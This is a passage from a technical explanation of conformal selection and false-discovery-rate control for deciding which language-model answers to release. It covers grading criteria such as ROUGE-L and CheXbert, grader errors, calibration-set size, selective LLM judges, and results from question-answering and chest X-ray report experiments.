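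Answer j and the n calibration answers form a pool of n + 1, and the recomputed p-values don't depend on which member of the pool is the new one. Let R₀ be the number of answers released if the other answers have their recomputed p-values and answer j has a p-value of zero. Given the pool and the other new answers, R₀ is fixed. By exchangeability, answer j is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks in the pool, so its p* is at or below αR₀/m with probability at most αR₀/m. By the same cancellation as before, answer j contributes at most α/m, so the m answers together contribute at most α.

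Gui and colleagues obtain their guarantee for language-model answers by applying this theorem to the clipped score.

Conformal p-values use most of the error allowance. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and the target FDR is 10%. If the system instead ranks each new answer against only the wrong calibration answers, the bound of Bates and colleagues applies, and the FDR is at most 2%. Conformal p-values are about five times smaller in this case, so they let the system release more answers, with an FDR close to 10%.

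### What the guarantee averages over

In the theorem, the language model, the trained scoring rule, the alignment criterion, the target and the sizes n and m are fixed. The expectation is over everything else, including the calibration questions and the new questions, the model's answers to both, the grades of those answers (unseen for the new questions), and any random tie-breaking.

Bates and colleagues stress that a guarantee of this kind holds on average over calibration sets, which may not satisfy a practitioner who has only one. If a team uses the same calibration set for years and that set contains too few high-scoring wrong answers, the team's error rate can exceed the target in batch after batch.

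The average also includes draws in which the system releases nothing, which count as zero. The FDR therefore equals the probability that the system releases anything times the average share of wrong answers when it does. If the system releases answers in only half of all draws, an FDR of 10% means that the share of wrong answers averages 20% in the draws where it releases any.

Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the average fraction of wrong answers over non-empty releases instead of the FDR, but no procedure that ever releases anything can guarantee this. If a model gets every question wrong, every non-empty release is 100% wrong. The FDR counts an empty release as zero, so controlling it at 10% in this case means releasing something in at most 10% of draws.

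### The smallest possible release

The finite calibration set limits how selective the procedure can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a release of R answers has to satisfy 1/(n + 1) ≤ αR/m. Rearranging gives

R ≥ m / (α(n + 1)).

With 100 calibration answers, a batch of 500 and a target of 5%, the right-hand side is 500/(0.05 × 101) = 99.01, so the system releases either at least 100 answers or none.

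This follows from how the FDR is estimated. Even if no wrong calibration answer scores above the cutoff, the 1 added to the count keeps the estimated number of errors in the batch at 500/101, or about five. To meet a 5% target, the release must then contain at least 100 answers. Each wrong calibration answer above the cutoff adds about five more estimated errors, which raises the minimum to 199 answers with one such answer and 298 with two.

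The minimum share of the batch is 1/(α(n + 1)), or about 20% here, regardless of batch size. Grading more calibration answers lowers the minimum. For the same batch, it falls to ten answers with 1,000 calibration answers and to five with 2,000. Relaxing the target to 10% with 100 calibration answers only halves it, to 50. If the target is below 1/(n + 1), the system can never release anything.

This limit may never affect a system that handles easy questions, because such a system releases hundreds of answers anyway. On hard questions, it can severely reduce power. Suppose that batches of 500 never contain more than 50 acceptable answers, and that the procedure must release either at least 100 answers or none. Every non-empty release is at least half wrong, so an FDR of 5% allows a release in at most 10% of draws. The power is therefore at most 10%, even if the confidence score separates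 right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Choi derives a general bound from this argument.

The true power can be far lower than such a bound. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider an outlier detector with 1,000 calibration points, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%. In this setting, the procedure must select at least ten points or none. If the batch contains ten outliers and the detector ranks them above every normal point, the procedure finds them all. If the batch contains five, the procedure finds only 3.1% of them on average, even with the same perfect ranking, because at least five normal points must also get very small p-values by chance before it can select anything. Choi's bound for this case is about 20%.

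Randomised p-values can fall below 1/(n + 1), the minimum for non-randomised conformal p-values. In *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, Deng and Fu (2026) study this remedy for tests in which the calibration set represents the null hypothesis. They prove that the FDR guarantee still holds if each p-value uses its own independent random draw and the calibration and null scores are jointly exchangeable given the rest.

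The system's gain from random draws depends partly on chance. Suppose 30 of the 500 new answers score above every wrong calibration answer, and the others score too low to help. The ordinary procedure releases none of the 30, because it needs at least 100 such answers. With random draws, the chance of releasing at least one is 30 × 0.05 × 101/500, or about 30%. When that happens, the system usually releases only one or two, and the draws rather than the confidence scores determine which.

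Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest draws to the highest-scoring answers can push the FDR above the target. They conclude that randomisation does not generally substitute for a larger calibration set.

### Comparison with the Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction tests every answer at level α/m, which is also the Benjamini-Hochberg bound for rank one. In the batch of ten, that level is 0.2/10 = 0.02, so the correction releases only the first two of the five answers that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure releases. When the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure releases anything, its cutoff is at least α/m, so it always releases at least as many answers as the Bonferroni correction.

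Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference between their procedure and the Bonferroni correction with data from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial made 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. At a 5% target, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and three comparisons have p-values below it, all concerning allergic reactions or bleeding. The difference in deaths has the fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095, which is above the Bonferroni threshold but below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.0133 for rank four.

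The gap between the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is often wider with conformal p-values, because Bonferroni cannot release any answers unless the calibration set is large enough for Benjamini-Hochberg to release as few as one. Jin and Candès ran into this limit with their HIV data and had to cut the test set to 1,000 compounds to compare the two methods.

In return, the correction keeps the chance of releasing any wrong answer at or below α, however the p-values depend on each other, because each of the m answers adds at most α/m to that chance. This guarantee is needed when the released answers go into a single document that one error would make useless. If each answer goes to a different person, it usually makes more sense to limit the share of wrong answers, which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does with far fewer graded questions.

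## What counts as a wrong answer

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of released answers that would fail the alignment criterion if someone checked them. Right answers can fail the criterion and wrong ones can pass, so a user who asks for at most 10% wrong answers needs to know how often wrong answers pass.

### Shared words and shared findings

In their question-answering tests, Gui and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures overlap using the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The answer "Solar system" shares two words with the reference "The Solar System", so it scores 4/5 and passes.

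One of their TriviaQA questions asks for the club where Sally Bowles works in the film *Cabaret*. The model answered "Kit Kat Klub", which is correct, but the reference answer spells the name as one word, "KitKat". The two texts have no word in common, so the criterion graded the answer wrong. Its confidence score of 0.505 was above the cutoff of 0.388, so the system released it, and a correct answer counted as a false discovery.

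A long answer can fail even when it contains the reference answer. "It is known as a double bagel" scores only 2/8 against the reference "bagel". A wrong answer can also pass, as "George Bush" does with a score of 2/4 against "George Washington".

For the X-ray reports, the criterion uses CheXbert, a model that reads a radiology report and marks each of 14 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Gui and colleagues reduce each mark to "positive" or "not positive". They count a generated report as acceptable if at least 12 of its 14 marks match those of the radiologist's report.

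A report can therefore pass with two findings wrong. One of the 14 observations is "no finding". If a scan shows a collapsed lung and nothing else, a generated report that calls it normal differs from the radiologist's on only two observations, collapsed lung and "no finding", so it passes. The criterion also treats a report that rules out pneumonia the same as one that calls pneumonia possible, because neither is positive.

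The 14 marks also do not record whether a condition has changed. In one example, the radiologist saw a substantial increase in cloudy areas in both lungs, while the generated report described little overall change. That report failed the criterion and the system withheld it, but no mark covers this mistake.

Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's grades can differ from human evaluation and suggest using human labels instead. A hospital could also require all 14 marks to match. The theorem would still apply, but fewer reports would count as acceptable, so the system would probably release fewer.

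### Grading by meaning

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as correct if it entails the reference, meaning that the reference must be true whenever the answer is. Textual entailment compares meanings instead of words, so "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" is accepted even if the reference gives the actor's full name, Thomas Andrew Felton. An exact-match rule would reject that answer.

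An answer passes if it entails the reference, so one that contains the reference's information plus a false detail still passes. An answer less specific than the reference should fail, but human graders may be more forgiving. One model was asked when the film about Benjamin Button came out and answered 2008. The reference was December 25, 2008. The year does not entail the day, and the model also got the film's title wrong, yet Lee and colleagues list the answer as correct. That grade may be sensible for someone who only wanted the year, but it does not follow the formal definition.

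Human graders can take such context into account, but they are expensive. Lee and colleagues hand-labelled 7,374 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and 4,595 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A language model can grade answers more cheaply. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to check whether an answer to a question meant the same as any of the references, regardless of wording. Such a grader would probably accept "Kit Kat Klub". But if its grades set the cutoff, the FDR guarantee applies to answers the model grades as wrong, and the model sometimes makes mistakes.

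### How grading errors change the guarantee

A wrong answer among those released either fails the criterion or passes it by mistake. In any batch, therefore,

truly wrong = graded wrong − right but graded wrong + wrong but graded acceptable.

Dividing each count by the number of released answers, and taking each share as zero if there are none, gives the same relation between shares. Averaging over draws of the calibration set and the batch turns the first two shares into the true FDR and the graded FDR. The procedure keeps the graded FDR at or below α, and subtracting the correct answers that failed can only lower the total. Hence

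true FDR ≤ α + expected share of releases that are wrong but graded acceptable.

Suppose the target is 10% and the system releases 200 answers, of which 18 (9%) would fail the grading criterion. Four of those 18 are actually right, like "Kit Kat Klub", and 12 of the 182 that pass (6% of the release) are actually wrong. So 18 − 4 + 12 = 26 answers are actually wrong, or 13% of the release. If every batch looked like this, the true FDR would be above the 10% target but within the bound of 10% + 6% = 16%.

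The added 6% is a share of the released answers. The grader's error rate over the whole batch can look much smaller, since 12 answers are only 2.4% of a batch of 500. Training can make the problem worse, because Gui and colleagues train the confidence score to predict the grade, and the score may end up high for the kinds of wrong answer that the criterion tends to accept. A developer could estimate the added share by having people check a sample of the answers that the system would release and the criterion accepts. The developer could then lower the target by that amount, but would need to check again at the new cutoff.

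Grading errors affect the FDR by changing how many calibration answers are counted as wrong. Suppose 400 calibration answers score above some cutoff and 20 of them are wrong, a true error rate of 5%.

- A lenient grader who passes half of the wrong answers counts ten, so the error rate looks like 2.5%. If the grader is equally lenient at every score, a target of 10% allows a true error rate of about 20%.
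- A careless grader who reverses 5% of all grades at random passes one of the 20 wrong answers but fails 19 of the 380 right ones. The count rises to 38 and the error rate looks like 9.5%, so the system withholds answers that it could have released.

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, found both effects in simulations with 1,000 calibration units and batches of 100. They added noise to the calibration outcomes and measured errors against the true outcomes of the new units. Noise that raised the outcomes on average pushed the FDR well above its target, and noise that lowered them severely reduced power. Even noise with a mean of zero reduced power by more than 20%. Yu, Wei and Jing also prove that symmetric noise keeps the FDR below the target when the calibration set is large and the target and the distribution of outcomes meet certain conditions.

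Their remedy is to model how the recorded labels differ from the true ones and use that model to correct the estimated number of false selections. The corrected procedure controls the FDR asymptotically, as the amount of data grows, whereas the original theorem holds at any sample size when the recorded labels are correct.

### Selective Generation

Lee and colleagues also had to handle grading errors, because they wanted to use answers that no person had graded. Their method either releases an answer or returns "I don't know", and it controls the probability that a released answer fails to entail the reference. They call this probability FDR-E, an entailment-based false discovery rate, but it is a selective risk. The user picks a limit ε and a failure probability δ. The selective risk should be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data.

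The supervised algorithm uses only human labels. At each candidate cutoff, it counts the wrong answers among the calibration answers that score high enough. From this count it computes a binomial upper bound, the highest true error rate still plausible. If all 100 such answers are right and δ is 0.02, the bound is 3.8%, because a higher error rate would produce 100 right answers less than 2% of the time. If the bound is within ε, the algorithm tries a lower cutoff, and otherwise it tries a higher one. It divides δ among the cutoffs it tries.

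The semi-supervised algorithm adds questions that have a reference answer but no human judgement of the model's answer. It creates pseudo-labels for them using an existing entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that the model's answer contradicts the reference. If that probability is low enough, the algorithm marks the answer correct. An irrelevant answer doesn't contradict the reference, so it can be wrongly marked correct. The algorithm therefore has to account for mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

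It does so with the same accounting as before. Among released answers,

true error rate = share marked wrong + share wrong but marked correct − share correct but marked wrong.

The algorithm bounds each term separately:

1. It computes a binomial upper bound on the share marked wrong. This needs only pseudo-labels, so the large unlabelled set can make the bound tight.
2. It uses the human labels to set the classifier's cutoff so that, with high probability, the share wrong but marked correct is at most a chosen level.
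3. It computes a lower bound on the share correct but marked wrong, again from the human labels.

If these values are 17%, 4% and 3%, the bound on the true error rate is 17 + 4 − 3 = 18%. A stricter classifier cutoff lowers the second term but raises the first by marking more answers wrong. The algorithm tries five levels for the second term and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound. It then combines this bound with the bound from the human-labelled answers alone, using weights that reflect the sizes of the two sets. The chances that the individual bounds fail add up to at most δ.

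Unlabelled data can therefore tighten only the first term, because measuring how often the classifier is wrong requires human labels.

The algorithm also chooses between two confidence scores, or applies a cutoff to both. One is the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the other measures how well repeated answers support it. If no cutoff meets the limit ε, the algorithm returns the cutoff with the lowest bound and reports that bound. A user who ignores the reported value may think the guarantee is stronger than it is.

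Lee and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions with ε = 25% and δ = 2%, using 10,000 unlabelled questions and three quarters of the human-labelled calibration answers. It released 73% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, of which 16% were wrong, and 32% of Alpaca-7B's, of which 7% were wrong. Alpaca's error rate is so far below the 25% limit that the bound must be loose, as they acknowledge. When they graded GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers by exact match instead, the method could not certify a 25% error rate in any of 100 random splits of the data.

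The benefit of the pseudo-labels is less clear. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Lee and colleagues compare the semi-supervised algorithm's 73% with 75% for the supervised algorithm, which used all the labels. But the 75% is an average over two confidence scores. With the better one, the agreement score, the supervised algorithm released 86% of answers, and its 22% error rate was still within the limit. For Alpaca-7B, their reported average implies that the supervised algorithm released about 41% of answers with the agreement score, against 32% for the semi-supervised one. The semi-supervised algorithm did use a quarter fewer human labels, and it did not require knowing which score was better.

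### Model judges that can abstain

Researchers have since applied selective methods to model judges, which grade the output of other models. A selective judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies judges that choose the better of two responses. These judges can favour whichever response comes first, so the method runs the judge in both orders and averages the two probabilities. The closer the average is to 50%, the less certain the verdict. The method then accepts as many verdicts as possible while the number of errors among the accepted calibration verdicts, plus one, is at most the target α times the number of those verdicts. With a 10% target and 500 accepted calibration verdicts, it allows up to 49 errors.

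A verdict counts as wrong when it disagrees with the recorded human preference. The tests used 2,000 pairs from each of three collections of human preferences, and four language-model judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At a 10% target, the error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%, averaged over 1,000 random splits. The tests left out pairs that people rated as ties, so the results do not cover cases where people have no preference.

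Badshah and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they say this rule keeps the selective risk at or below α for any exchangeable data. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its certainty is unrelated to whether it is right. Its ten most certain calibration verdicts still have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of being all correct. If they are, the rule will accept some new verdicts at a 10% target, and those will be wrong 20% of the time. The tests do not show this failure, probably because the judges' certainty was informative and each calibration set had 1,000 pairs.

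Earlier guarantees rely on the assumption that a judge disagrees with people less when it is more confident. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that this no longer reliably holds as the number of candidate responses grows beyond two. Its method first makes a shortlist that contains the human favourite with high probability. The judge then picks one response from the shortlist or abstains.

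In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a judge labels factual answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. If the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the judge is still uncertain, it abstains. Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, model and dataset.

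On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the system accepted 74% of one judge's verdicts at a 20% target, compared with 5% when it could not search. Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain to the retrieved evidence. But in their results, the second prompt raised acceptance to 57% even when it contained no search results, so most of the gain on this dataset seems to come from the prompt.

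The proof covers a pair of certainty thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments search the calibration data for the best pair. Correcting for that search restores the guarantee but can greatly reduce the share of verdicts accepted. For the same judge at a 20% target, that share fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions.

The choice of grader matters even more in some cases. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded the answers, so an "error" was a disagreement with that model. On Natural Questions at a 15% target, the system accepted 56% of another judge's verdicts under this grading, but none under exact match or a word-overlap rule. Those rules mark many correct answers as wrong, so a judge that marks them correct appears mistaken.

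Even if a system limits the share of wrong verdicts, a larger share of the answers the judge approves can be wrong. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge approves the answer in 400 of the 1,000. If all 100 mistakes are among those 400, a quarter of the approved answers are wrong, although only 10% of the verdicts are.

A developer could also use a selective judge to grade the calibration set for conformal selection. The judge's mistakes would enter the bound on the true FDR like those of any other grader. The judge is also likely to abstain on harder questions. If the developer dropped those questions, the calibration set would be easier than the batch and no longer exchangeable with it, so people would have to grade those answers instead.

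## Conformal Alignment tested on question answering and X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues brought conformal selection to generated text with a method called Conformal Alignment. Earlier uses had a numerical outcome that an ordinary predictive model could estimate. A free-text answer has no such number, so they graded the answers with automatic criteria, used the grade as the outcome, and trained a small classifier to predict it. Automatic grading also let them repeat each experiment 500 times without paying anyone to read the answers.

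### From graded questions to a release

The procedure needs a set of questions with reference answers and a batch of new questions without them. It has four steps:

1. The language model answers all the questions, and the alignment criterion grades the answers that have a reference.
2. The system splits the graded questions at random into three parts. In the main tests, 20% went to tuning the settings of some features, 50% to training the classifier and 30% to the calibration set.
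3. The classifier learns to estimate the probability that an answer is acceptable. This estimate is the confidence score.
4. The system scores the calibration answers and the new answers, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the resulting conformal p-values.

The language model stays fixed, and the classifier can be as simple as logistic regression. Gui and colleagues got similar results with random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees.

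### Agreement among repeated answers

For question answering, the classifier used 13 features. One is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true.

The other 12 features measure how well repeated answers agree. The model answers each question 20 times. The system may release the first answer and uses the other 19 only for comparison. If the model has learned the answer, it will probably keep giving it, but otherwise its answers may vary.

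Three of the 12 features are fairly simple. Lexical similarity is the word overlap among the 20 answers, measured by ROUGE-L. The other two use a separate model, DeBERTa-large, to group answers that have the same meaning. One is the number of groups, and the other, semantic entropy, measures how evenly the answers are spread among them.

The remaining nine come from treating the 20 answers as a network in which more similar answers have stronger links. Gui and colleagues used three summaries of this network: how strongly an answer is linked to the others (its degree), how far it lies from the centre (its eccentricity), and roughly how many clusters the answers form. They computed each summary with three measures of similarity. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. "Kit Kat Klub" and "the Kit Kat Klub"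 share three of four words, so their similarity is 0.75. The other two use DeBERTa's estimates of whether one answer entails or contradicts another.

To see which features helped, Gui and colleagues trained the classifier on one feature at a time. With OPT-13B on TriviaQA, degree and eccentricity based on Jaccard similarity gave the highest power, while the model's assessment of its own answer and the number of meaning groups gave the lowest. The ranking was similar for LLaMA-2-13B-chat. In a separate analysis of classifiers trained on all the features, the number of meaning groups contributed almost nothing.

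The group count may do badly because it ignores group sizes. The count is two whether 20 answers split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. Semantic entropy separates these cases, with values of about 0.20 and 0.69 if every answer has equal weight.

Jaccard similarity may have done well partly because of how answers were graded. The criterion for an acceptable answer also measured shared words, so a feature based on shared words might predict the grade better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. But this can't be the whole explanation, because features based on Jaccard similarity also did best on the X-ray reports, where the criterion compares medical findings.

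A batch of 500 new questions requires sampling 10,000 answers, and each question produces 190 pairs to compare. Gui and colleagues call the method lightweight because it doesn't retrain the language model, but sampling and comparing so many answers would add substantial computation to a system that answers many questions.

### Results on TriviaQA and CoQA

Gui and colleagues tested two open 13-billion-parameter models from Meta, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 from CoQA. The models had to answer the TriviaQA questions from memory, while each CoQA prompt included the passage the question was about. Each repetition drew a new set of graded questions and a new batch of 500, and the target false discovery rates ran from 5% to 95% in steps of five points.

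The average false discovery proportion stayed within the target at every level, for both models and both datasets. Only targets below the model's overall error rate test the procedure, because above that rate the system can release every answer and the FDR equals the error rate. On TriviaQA, the FDR levelled off at no more than 25% for LLaMA-2 and at about 50% for OPT.

The calibration questions and the batch were drawn at random from the same pool, so they were exchangeable by design. The experiments therefore measure the procedure's power and confirm that it works as the theorem predicts, but they can't show whether real users' questions would be exchangeable with a developer's calibration set.

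At a 5% false discovery rate target on TriviaQA, power was about 50% for LLaMA-2 and close to zero for OPT. If LLaMA-2 gets 375 of 500 questions right, the system would release about 188 correct answers and about ten wrong ones. A person who takes over the 300 or so withheld questions would find that the model had answered more than 60% of them correctly.

Gui and colleagues suggest that developers could use FDR and power curves to compare language models. But power depends both on how often a model is right and on how well the confidence score separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so a model that is right more often could still have lower power if its mistakes were harder to detect.

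### The model's own confidence

Treating the model's self-assessment as accurate failed on TriviaQA, as it had on CoQA. The FDR exceeded the target, yet the system released a smaller share of the acceptable answers than it did with Conformal Alignment.

The lower power suggests that the model's ratings also rank its answers poorly, because a rule that was only too lenient would release more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Calibration can correct only the leniency. When Gui and colleagues trained the classifier on the self-assessment alone and then calibrated it, the FDR stayed within the target, but power remained lower than with the better features. With OPT at low targets, the system released almost nothing.

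They also noticed that LLaMA-2, the more capable model, seemed more overconfident than OPT, and suggested that more capable models may generally be more overconfident. Two models are too few to establish that. Unlike OPT, LLaMA-2-13B-chat had also been trained for conversation, which could have affected its confidence.

### How many graded questions it takes

Gui and colleagues ran the tests with 100, 500 and 2,000 graded questions in total, but only 30% of these went into the calibration set, whose size n helps determine the smallest possible release. For a batch of m = 500 and a target of α = 5%, the formula m/(α(n + 1)) gives minimums of 323, 67 and 17 answers, rounded up.

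| Graded questions | Tuning | Training | Calibration | Smallest non-empty release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 323 |
| 500 | 100 | 250 | 150 | 67 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 17 |

With 100 graded questions, the system has to release at least 323 answers, almost two thirds of the batch, or none. A single wrong calibration answer above the cutoff would raise that minimum to 646, more than the batch contains, so nothing could be released. LLaMA-2 has a chance of meeting these conditions because about 375 of its answers are acceptable. OPT gets only about 250 right, so any release would include at least about 73 wrong answers, or 23%. To keep the FDR at 5%, the system could release OPT's answers in at most about 22% of draws.

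But a small calibration set doesn't fully explain OPT's poor result. With 2,000 graded questions, the minimum is 17, which should be easy to reach when 250 answers are right. The confidence score would have to pick out a group of OPT's answers in which at most about one in 20 was wrong, and it apparently could not.

Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred graded questions are enough. Increasing the number from 500 to 2,000 improved power only slightly, mostly at low targets, but made the results more stable. The way the FDR is estimated helps explain the added stability. To release about 200 of LLaMA-2's answers at a 5% target, the system can allow about ten wrong calibration answers above the cutoff when the calibration set has 600 answers. With 150 answers, it can allow only one or two, so a single wrong answer that happens to score high can move the cutoff a long way.

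They also varied the split of the 2,000 graded questions. Using more than 20% for tuning did not help. Training on 10% or 70% gave slightly less power than training on 30% or 50%, because 10% is too little data to train a good classifier and 70% leaves only 200 answers for calibration. They recommend training on 30% to 50%. Methods that use the same graded answers for both training and calibration can avoid this trade-off.

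### Chest X-ray reports

The second application used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Gui and colleagues built a report-writing model by joining Vision Transformer, an image model, to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They reduced each scan to 224 by 224 pixels and trained the combined model on 43,300 images, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

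The model then wrote ten reports for each remaining scan. The first was the candidate for release, and the others were used to measure agreement. The classifier used the same features as before except for the self-assessment, which this model couldn't provide.

Over 500 repetitions, the FDR again stayed within the target. Power was lower than in question answering, which Gui and colleagues attribute to the harder task and the limited training of the report-writing model. They expect better-trained models to do better. As with the trivia questions, 500 graded scans gave nearly as much power as 2,000.

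Features that rely on DeBERTa did somewhat worse than those based on shared words, possibly because reports are longer and more complicated than trivia answers. At low targets, classifiers trained only on the number of meaning groups, or only on eccentricity measured by contradiction, often released nothing.

Gui and colleagues repeated the test of different splits with only 100 graded scans. At a 5% target, training on 70 scans leaves ten for calibration, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/11, or about 9%, so the system can never release a report. Training on 50 leaves 30 for calibration, and the system can then release reports only if it releases at least 65% of the batch. Training on 30 leaves 50 and lowers this minimum to 39%. They recommend training on 30% to 50% of the graded scans, which includes both splits, but the lower end is probably safer for a strict target.

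In one example of a successful release, the generated report described clear lungs and a normal heart outline, with no fluid or collapsed lung, and the radiologist agreed. The report's confidence score was 0.875, above the cutoff of 0.592, so the system released it. The radiologist had also noted mild degenerative changes in the spine, which the generated report left out. The omission didn't count against the report under the criterion, but a doctor who relied on the generated report would not learn of those changes.

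The criterion is only whether at least 12 of the 14 findings match, so it also treats a report with three wrong findings the same as one with ten. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends selection to graded risks, such as the number of key findings on which two reports differ, and limits the average risk of the released reports. When the risk can only be 0 or 1, this average is the FDR.

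### Tests on newer models

The models in these experiments are old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, OPT from 2022 and LLaMA-2 from 2023. The theorem holds for any model, so the FDR should stay within the target for newer ones too. The power results are much less informative about current systems, which make fewer mistakes and may make them in different ways.

*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025), which adapts selection to a stream of questions, again used LLaMA-2-13B-chat on TriviaQA and CoQA. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*. They wanted models to label datasets and to keep only the labels that can be trusted, but they used the same error measure, FDR.

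Huang and colleagues' method, Conformal Labeling, ranks each new answer against only the wrong calibration answers, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a looser target. If K of the n calibration answers are wrong, the target becomes α(n + 1)/(K + 1). By Choi's relation between the two kinds of p-value, this is the same selection rule as Conformal Alignment's, apart from some randomisation. In practice, they use a ready-made confidence score instead of training a classifier, which leaves all the graded answers for calibration.

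Because of this equivalence, Conformal Labeling's comparison with the "standard" Benjamini-Hochberg procedure shows no advantage over Conformal Alignment. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Conformal Labeling had a power of 94.75% with one model, while the standard procedure had only 0.10%. The standard procedure uses the same p-values but not the looser target. Since the model got only 6.6% of the problems wrong, the standard procedure's FDR could be at most about 6.6% of the 5% target, or 0.33%, a restriction that Conformal Alignment doesn't have.

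Huang and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 random splits, and the table shows a selection. MedMCQA and MMLU contain multiple-choice questions, the first from medical exams and the second on many academic subjects. HumanEval+ contains programming problems.

| Questions | Model | Target | Wrong overall | FDR | Power | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 40.4% | 9.9% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
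| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 28.9% | 9.9% | 70.0% | 55.2% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 18.2% | 10.0% | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 5% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 47.8% | 47.6% |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

Selection was most useful on the medical questions. Llama-3.1-70B got 28.9% of them wrong, but the system could release more than half of its answers with an FDR just under 10%. The confidence score was the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. This is also a form of the model's own confidence, but the calibration set determined the cutoff. Tests on this dataset with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration questions agreed with the earlier finding that a few hundred are enough, since stability improved most between 100 and 500.

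The programming result is much less informative. An error rate of 0.6% on 164 problems is one wrong answer, so a system that released everything would easily meet a 5% target. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was already so close to the target on MATH-500 that the system had to withhold only about 5% of its answers. As models improve, easy benchmarks will become less useful for testing selection unless the target falls along with the error rate. But stricter targets require more calibration data. Even with 600 calibration answers, a system with a 1% target and a batch of 500 would have to release at least 84 answers or none, unless the p-values are randomised.

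The DeepSeek model's result on MATH-500 is the most instructive failure. Its overall error rate was only slightly above the target, yet the system released on average only 47.6% of all answers and 47.8% of the correct ones. Choosing answers at random would have done almost as well. The confidence score, which was based on the passages where the model was least sure of its next word, evidently did little to separate right solutions from wrong ones. The FDR still met the target, probably because many repetitions released few answers or none.

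Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, on rating the sentiment of texts. They asked it for a range instead of a single number, then used the midpoint as its prediction and the width as its uncertainty. The FDR was below the 10% target in every test, but power depended heavily on how much error they allowed. Power was 5% when they allowed a squared error of up to 0.05, 53% at 0.06 and 95% at 0.07.

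All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so they too are behind the best systems of late 2026. The results still suggest that a developer with a newer model should look for more power in the agreement among repeated answers. On the mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues got higher power by replacing the word-by-word score with the share of repeated solutions that reached the same final answer. Agreement had also been the best guide in the experiments with LLaMA-2 and OPT.

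## Releasing more answers at the same error target

The FDR guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a useless one, but the number of answers released depends heavily on the score. Apart from switching to a better language model, a developer can release more answers at the same target by ranking answers better or using the graded ones more fully.

### The best possible ranking

With a small calibration set, the score cutoff moves around from one draw to the next. Jin and Candès work out where it settles when the calibration set and the batch are both very large. With the clipped score, the estimated FDR at a cutoff t approaches the true share of wrong answers among those scoring at least t. The procedure's cutoff approaches the lowest t at which this share is within the target α. Power approaches the share of all acceptable answers that score above that cutoff. (The limit requires the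 share to cross α cleanly. If it stayed at exactly α over a range of scores, chance could put the cutoff anywhere in that range.)

The best score is therefore the one that puts the most acceptable answers above the cutoff. Let π be the probability that an answer is right, given everything the system can measure about it, and let α be the target error rate. Releasing the answer adds 1 − π wrong answers on average and raises the number allowed by α, so it uses 1 − π − α of the error allowance. At a 10% target, an answer with π = 0.60 uses 0.30 and one with π = 0.85 uses 0.05. An answer with π = 0.99 adds 0.09 to the allowance.

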